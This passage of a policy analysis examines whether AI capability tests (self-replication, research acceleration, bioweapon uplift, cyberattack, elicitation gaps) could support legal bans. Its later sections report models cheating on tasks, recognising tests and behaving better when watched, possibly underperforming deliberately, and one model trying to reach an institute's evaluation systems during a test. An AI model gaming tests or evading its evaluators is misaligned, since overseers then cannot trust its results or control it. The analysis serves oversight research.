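In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Reuters reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments ran the controlling model elsewhere and did not show self-replication. As with the Fudan study, the disagreement is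 about how much a system must do for itself to count as replicating.

Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using replication as a condition for release. Anthropic's original policy made it a trigger for stronger safeguards, Air and colleagues note, but the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a launch. A legislature that wanted a replication threshold could not copy one from either company's current policy.

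### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures something more general, which is how long a task an AI agent can complete. It uses mostly software tasks and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes that takes a person 12 hours, but it can be expected to fail half the tasks of that length.

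A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate, but at 1 hour and 10 minutes for 80%. A ban on agents with a horizon of eight hours or more would therefore cover this model only if the drafters chose the 50% rate. The horizon also depends on the tasks tested. When AISI applied the method to cyber tasks, it found that the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

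METR is also running out of sufficiently long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models. To measure them properly, METR would need tasks that take people days or weeks, which are expensive to build and to time.

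### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A long time horizon suggests that a model could do research, but it doesn't measure how much the model speeds research up. Tests of research skill have the same limitation, and they quickly become too easy. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, went from roughly 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how AI affects the pace of AI development, and that measuring this effect requires evidence from inside companies.

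METR obtained such evidence between August and October 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing, training compute, staff surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

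The main published measurement uses a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

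Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI had caused about 80% of it. Taken literally, 80% of the 0.9 increase means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

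Outsiders cannot check this attribution. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to state whether they depended on hidden material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

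### What has to double?

A company can describe the same acceleration with very different numbers, as a calculation in Cotra's essay illustrates. Models improve through more training compute, which contributes growth *c*, and better algorithms, which contribute growth *a*. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute 2(*a* + *c*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their former contribution. If compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

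Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times as much.

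Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which is consistent with Cotra's figure of ten, but such reports are weak support. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people struggle to judge such effects accurately. Cotra acknowledges that the figure of ten is very uncertain. Still, a law against AI "doubling the pace of research" would need to specify whether it means overall progress, algorithmic progress or researchers' output, because on Cotra's assumptions one company could truthfully report speed-ups of 2, 3 and 10 in the same month.

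### Observed or expected progress

Anthropic's threshold is based on overall progress. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a confidential version. It gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*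 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic then stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced on 10 November that it had. Its policy accepts either observed or expected progress, so the announcement could have been based on expected progress alone.

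Acting on expectations is sensible for a company that wants to prepare early, and a false alarm does it relatively little harm. Expectations would be an awkward basis for punishment, because a regulator would have to prove that a forecast was sound, and a company could avoid liability by being less candid about its forecasts. But a rule that counted only observed progress would take effect late, since METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the new rate.

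### Google DeepMind's different finding

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

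The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of research speed. Programming may never have been the slowest part of the work, and engineers may write more code of little value when code is easy to produce. Anthropic may really have accelerated more than DeepMind, but the two findings are hard to compare because each relies on the company's own index and private data. DeepMind's position also seems to have changed quickly. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

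### Which measures could serve as a legal test?

A test of the whole chain is the best candidate for measuring replication, because a court can understand its end point, a working copy running on a machine that had none before. The law would have to specify what the system starts with, how well defended the target is, and whether installing another model counts. It would also have to require enough attempts to estimate the success rate reliably, since GPT-5.4's 12 successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

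The permitted success rate is harder to set, because even a low one can be dangerous. Copies multiply if each produces more than one further copy on average before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, 17 attempts per copy are enough. How long a copy survives matters as much as its ability to break in, and the Palisade test did not measure survival. A legislature could reasonably choose a low limit, but if it also adopted Palisade's easy targets, several models available in spring 2026 would exceed that limit, including one that anybody can download. Harder targets would keep those models legal, but would also permit systems that can spread to poorly defended machines.

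Regulators could use scores on separate steps to decide which models must take the full test. Low scores alone should not exempt a model, because a failed test is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Regulators could also use time horizons for screening, but these would be a poor basis for a ban, because many customers pay for models that can complete a day's programming unaided.

The measures of research speed are not yet good enough to support a penalty. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, and METR's confidence interval extends well below and well above it. How much of the speedup is due to AI is also open to dispute. These measures could more plausibly trigger a reporting duty or a temporary restriction such as the waiting period Amodei proposes, where a mistaken finding would delay a company by some months. The regulator would still need a legal right to the internal data. METR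 saw Anthropic's records with the company's permission, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

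## How can help with building weapons be measured?

Evaluators can test replication on an AI system alone, but help with a weapon depends on both the system and the person it advises. Evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with the system than similar people do without it. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every study measures a substitute, such as an exam, a written plan or laboratory work on a safe organism. As a result, the evidence about what models know is much stronger than the evidence about what people can do with them.

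### The choice of baseline

Suppose 15% of untrained people complete a laboratory task with help from a new AI model. The measured uplift depends on which group they are compared with. The table shows invented success rates for three possible comparison groups.

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 2% | 7.5 times | 13 percentage points |
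| Ordinary internet, no AI | 8% | 1.9 times | 7 percentage points |
| Internet and last year's model | 12% | 1.25 times | 3 percentage points |

A law banning models that double a novice's chance of success would cover this model only if the comparison group had no internet. A law banning models that raise that chance by five percentage points would also cover it under the second baseline, but not under the third. Ratios and differences can give very different impressions of rare events. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples the chance of success, but 996 people in 1,000 still fail. Whether that rise is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm one success does.

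Researchers often use the internet without AI as a baseline, which is roughly what an attacker had before chatbots. This baseline has become artificial, since search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Even so, four of the 76 people in their internet group reported using AI occasionally. An older model is a more realistic baseline, but that baseline changes with every release, so a law would have to fix a date for it.

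### Knowledge benchmarks

The cheapest method is to give the model an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include an image. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, against an expert baseline of 22%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards).

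These scores don't measure uplift, because nobody uses the model's answers to do anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, since Beam's evaluators used only the text questions and left out the other 172 of the 279 in the full set.

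Scores also depend on the format of the questions. *LABBench2* (2026) rebuilt an older biology benchmark so that models had to write their own answers and often find the relevant document or file first. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. A model that beats the experts with a score of 57% also still gets 43% of the questions wrong. An expert might notice the wrong answers, but a novice probably wouldn't.

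A legislature could easily base a ban on an exam score, and it might choose the experts' score as the limit. Leading models had exceeded that score by early 2025, but laboratory evidence from later that year does not show that novices with help from models could do what the experts can.

### Written plans and computer tasks

In controlled trials, some participants use the AI model, others have only the internet, and graders score the work of both groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two early trials. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in the accuracy of their answers about creating biological threats, which was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

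Both trials used models far weaker than today's, and RAND's participants also had trouble with refusals. In OpenAI's trial, experts may have benefited more than beginners. Accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 points among biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 among students, although neither rise was statistically significant. If that pattern is real, a threshold defined by help to novices could miss the people AI helps first.

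The more recent *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and another 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer coding tasks.

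One of those eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test itself. The study therefore shows that novices can get good exam answers from a model, but not that they can use those answers. The models also did better alone than with novices, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could provide.

The choice of unit can change the conclusion even within one trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a virology trial in which the average score rose from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 among people using the model with agent tools. But people using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The uplift is therefore large when measured by score, but it might be close to zero when measured by the number of plans that would work.

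Developers also ask specialists to judge a model's help directly. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. An average of such ratings would not be a strong basis for a prohibition.

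In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model had closed much of the gap in expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise couldn't test whether they were right.

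### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier public studies of such work had involved at most ten people or lasted only a short time.

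The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a safe virus as a stand-in. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

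After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

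### Why exam scores and laboratory results diverge

One explanation is that experts write benchmark questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. Novices may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues also suspect that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

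Some commentators concluded that the real barrier was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) disputes this, based on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, only 12 of whom (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%.

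The models in the trial often gave wrong advice at the computer stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well people do at the manual stage, because those who chose correctly were perhaps more careful in general. Still, part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was due to gaps in the models' knowledge, which has since improved. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models than its headline result suggests.

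*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience offers little protection against misuse, because the simplest path needs only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it.

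### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. Because so few people in either group completed the central tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This chance of getting a significant result when an effect is real is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

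n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, a trial needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 people in each group, or 392 in total, more than two and a half times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. By the same formula, a trial with 76 people per group would detect such a rise only about 40% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, also a doubling, would take about 430 people per group.

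A trial with 392 participants would take about 61,000 hours of laboratory time if each person spent 156 hours, the length of the 2025 trial. No developer could run such a trial for every model. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, and its results appeared six months after the last session.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a co-author of that randomised controlled trial (RCT), accepts that long studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends a separate programme of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. The co-author thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to run such trials, rather than money. Trials of how much AI helps experts would be substantially harder to design.

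A regulator could follow this plan and judge most models by benchmark scores, using the trials to check what the scores mean. It would then have to ban a model based on laboratory evidence about an earlier one, possibly from a different company. The developer could object that the two models differ, and the reanalysis of the DNA task shows that models a year apart can differ meaningfully.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

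Developers have acted before trials were conclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic therefore released it under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. For later models, the safeguards against this risk have included filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of model weights.

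OpenAI did something similar. In June 2025 it warned that some of its next models would probably reach the "High" biological classification (Fortune, 2025). It then applied that classification as a precaution in the launch where it admitted it had no definitive evidence.

The Claude Opus 4 series was among the models in the laboratory trial that summer, so the trial comes close to testing Anthropic's precaution. AI users completed the central tasks no more often than the internet group, but the estimate for a typical task doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Opus 4 would therefore have been legal under a ban that required proof of uplift, but not under one that required the developer to prove there was none.

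Even when precaution leads only to safeguards, it can block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the blocked requests had been harmless.

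### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic now has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

Little has changed on the lower threshold since Opus 4. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed CB-1, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as having done so. It added that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. That is sensible for a company, but a regulator enforcing a ban could not leave the question open, because the model's legality would depend on the answer.

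Anthropic now has to judge whether its models cross the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found several of the same weaknesses.

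Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a planning exercise in which no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what score would have reached it. Without a figure set in advance, each new model can look like a modest improvement on the last, and a court would have nothing to compare the results with.

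Anthropic sells this model in two versions. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both versions use the same underlying model, so a ban on the weights would treat them alike.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattack capability is easier to test because the test can closely resemble the real task. Evaluators can put a copy of a real program on an isolated network, tell the AI system to break in, and check whether it succeeds. They don't need volunteers or a safe stand-in organism, and they can repeat the test many times. A system that can complete an attack alone plainly has the capability, but human uplift still matters because a model may also help a criminal who does part of the work.

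OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, also called "Critical", is written in these terms. According to OpenAI, a model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws) without human intervention. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

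In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated its previous models no higher than High. Within weeks, the system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic has used precautionary wording for the lower threshold since May 2025.

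Interpreting cyber tests still involves judgement. A score of 100% means the test was too easy to show how far the ability extends. A copied system on an isolated network has no security staff to notice an intruder, and testers cannot lawfully attack a real power grid to see what would happen. OpenAI used expert assessments as well as test results, and its threshold includes the word "many" without specifying a number.

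Anthropic's findings also show that a high score isn't enough to determine which threshold a model has reached. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card, but Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

Despite this clearer finding, OpenAI released Astra widely, as its framework allows once adequate safeguards are in place. It first delayed public access and added containment measures. Under a capability ban with the same wording, the system card would have been an admission of a breach. Companies would then have a strong reason to test less thoroughly or publish less, unless the law also required thorough testing and publication of the results.

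## What does it prove when a model fails a dangerous-capability test?

A single break-in to a test server proves that an AI system has the ability, but failure shows only that the evaluators' efforts didn't bring it out. Under a capability ban, a regulator would have to clear models based on such failures, even though they are weaker evidence than a success.

Even a success needs checking, because models sometimes cheat. The AI Security Institute monitors its capability tests for this. During one cyber test that an accidental fault had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A model may also succeed at a task that only loosely resembles the real danger. When Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run a simulated influence campaign, the model scored within the range the company associates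 with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulations rather than people.

### No success in 60 attempts

Suppose a model completes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it never succeeds in *n* attempts is

P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 60 attempts, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. Evaluators who see 60 failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no higher than about 5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

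A model with a success rate below 5% can still be very dangerous. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has a 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 74% chance of failing all 60 attempts in such a test. But a user who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99% chance of at least one success.

Evaluators can lower the limit by running more attempts. They need about 600 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.5%. To be 95% confident that a user with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, they need about 58,000 failures in a row. That many attempts may be practical for short questions, but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

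A rare success matters more when the user can recognise it. A criminal with 1,000 programs for breaking into a server can run them all and keep the five that work. A novice with 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions would have to carry out each one in a laboratory to find out whether it works.

The calculation also holds only for the elicitation the evaluators used. More attempts reduce the role of luck, but if the prompt was badly chosen, even six thousand runs would give a precise estimate only of how well the model performs with that prompt.

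### The elicitation gap

A developer's test result is a lower bound on what its model can do, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues, because other people may get more out of the model than the developer did. The difference between what the developer got and what others could get is called the elicitation gap. It can arise when testers word the task poorly or leave out a tool that real users would have, such as a web browser. Testers may also stop an agent after an hour when it needed a day, or score its first answer when a user would generate a hundred and pick the best. They may also skip training the model on the task itself, which somebody with the weights could do.

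In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements. They reviewed published techniques of five types: tools, prompting methods, agent programs, ways of selecting among several answers, and ways of generating better training data. They compared these by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models they covered are now very old, so the exact multiples may not apply today.

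Evaluators at METR similarly found in 2024 that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation.

How well recent models perform still depends on the prompt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of questions for drawing out a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Questions that worked well on one model could produce results little better than guessing on another. Using the same questions for every model understated the ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model, GPT-5.4, did about as well with the standard questions as with questions chosen for it,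 but the researchers could not have known this in advance. An inspector who used one fixed script for every company's models would have the same problem.

A model's failure is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test detects the ability in models that have it. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a forbidden ability. If the test detects the ability in 50% of the models that have it, a failure lowers that chance to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If the test detects it in 90% of them, a failure lowers the chance to about 4%. Nobody knows this detection rate for a new model, although regulators could estimate it over time by recording how often users find abilities that earlier tests missed.

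### When the hardest tasks are too easy

Evaluators can't establish an upper bound on a model's ability without tasks that it fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on trends from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and wanted more time, tests and information before it could be more confident.

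Later evaluations relied even more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

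These are expert opinions and may well be right. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's decisions about thresholds "a function of vibes", but thinks most of them turn out well.

### Models that recognise the test

Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results may overstate what models notice unprompted.

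Models don't always mention it when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who search a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion would miss most cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and real ones produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined, but outsiders usually can't access the internals of a company's best models.

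The figures for late 2026 are higher again. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's system card for the model gives 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, but counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed, from readings of the model's internals, to have shaped a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

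Chinese models show the same trend. They went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This result is only suggestive, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they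 otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent what the evaluation was for made a large difference to its performance, and giving it a false purpose shifted its performance substantially the other way. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference.

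Most of this research is about how models choose to behave, but a capability ban depends on what they can do. A model that recognises a test keeps its abilities, so awareness matters here only if it lowers the score. Models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, but as of December 2025 the AI Security Institute had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model may also score badly simply because it has misunderstood what the testers want. Either way, the failure would be weaker evidence of inability than it looks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as limitations the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common, and covert capabilities stronger, than it believes.

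### Requiring more effort from testers

The most direct remedy is a minimum standard for elicitation. One company's safety framework requires testers to match the resources of the attackers it worries about, and lists fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and teams of agents as ways to do this. Stelling and colleagues gave that company 75% on this criterion, a high score for their study, but wanted more detail on the resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computation it used for fine-tuning.

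A regulator would also have to set in law how much skill and effort inspectors should put into a test. If they test a model as a novice would use it, they will miss what a skilled criminal could do. If they test it as a national laboratory would, they will find more dangers, but the law will also ban models that no ordinary criminal could make dangerous. If inspectors give the model enough special tools and training on the task, their own work starts to account for much of the result. They would also have created a system with the ability the law forbids, so they would need an exemption and good security.

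Disclosure is a less demanding requirement. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds on what a model can do, along with the test conditions, so that others can see what the testers didn't try. Disclosure bans no harmless models, but it doesn't stop a dangerous one unless someone acts on the information.

### Safety margins

A regulator can allow for the elicitation gap by acting at a test score below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose a law forbids models that can complete some task in at least 20% of attempts with the best elicitation. In the invented example below, a dangerous model can reach 25% and a lawful one 12%. Inspectors test each model 60 times. Without a margin, they ban a model that succeeds at least 12 times (20%), and with a margin they lower that threshold to six (10%).

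| Share of the model's best success rate that testers bring out | Successes that trigger a ban | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of banning the lawful model |
|---|---|---|---|
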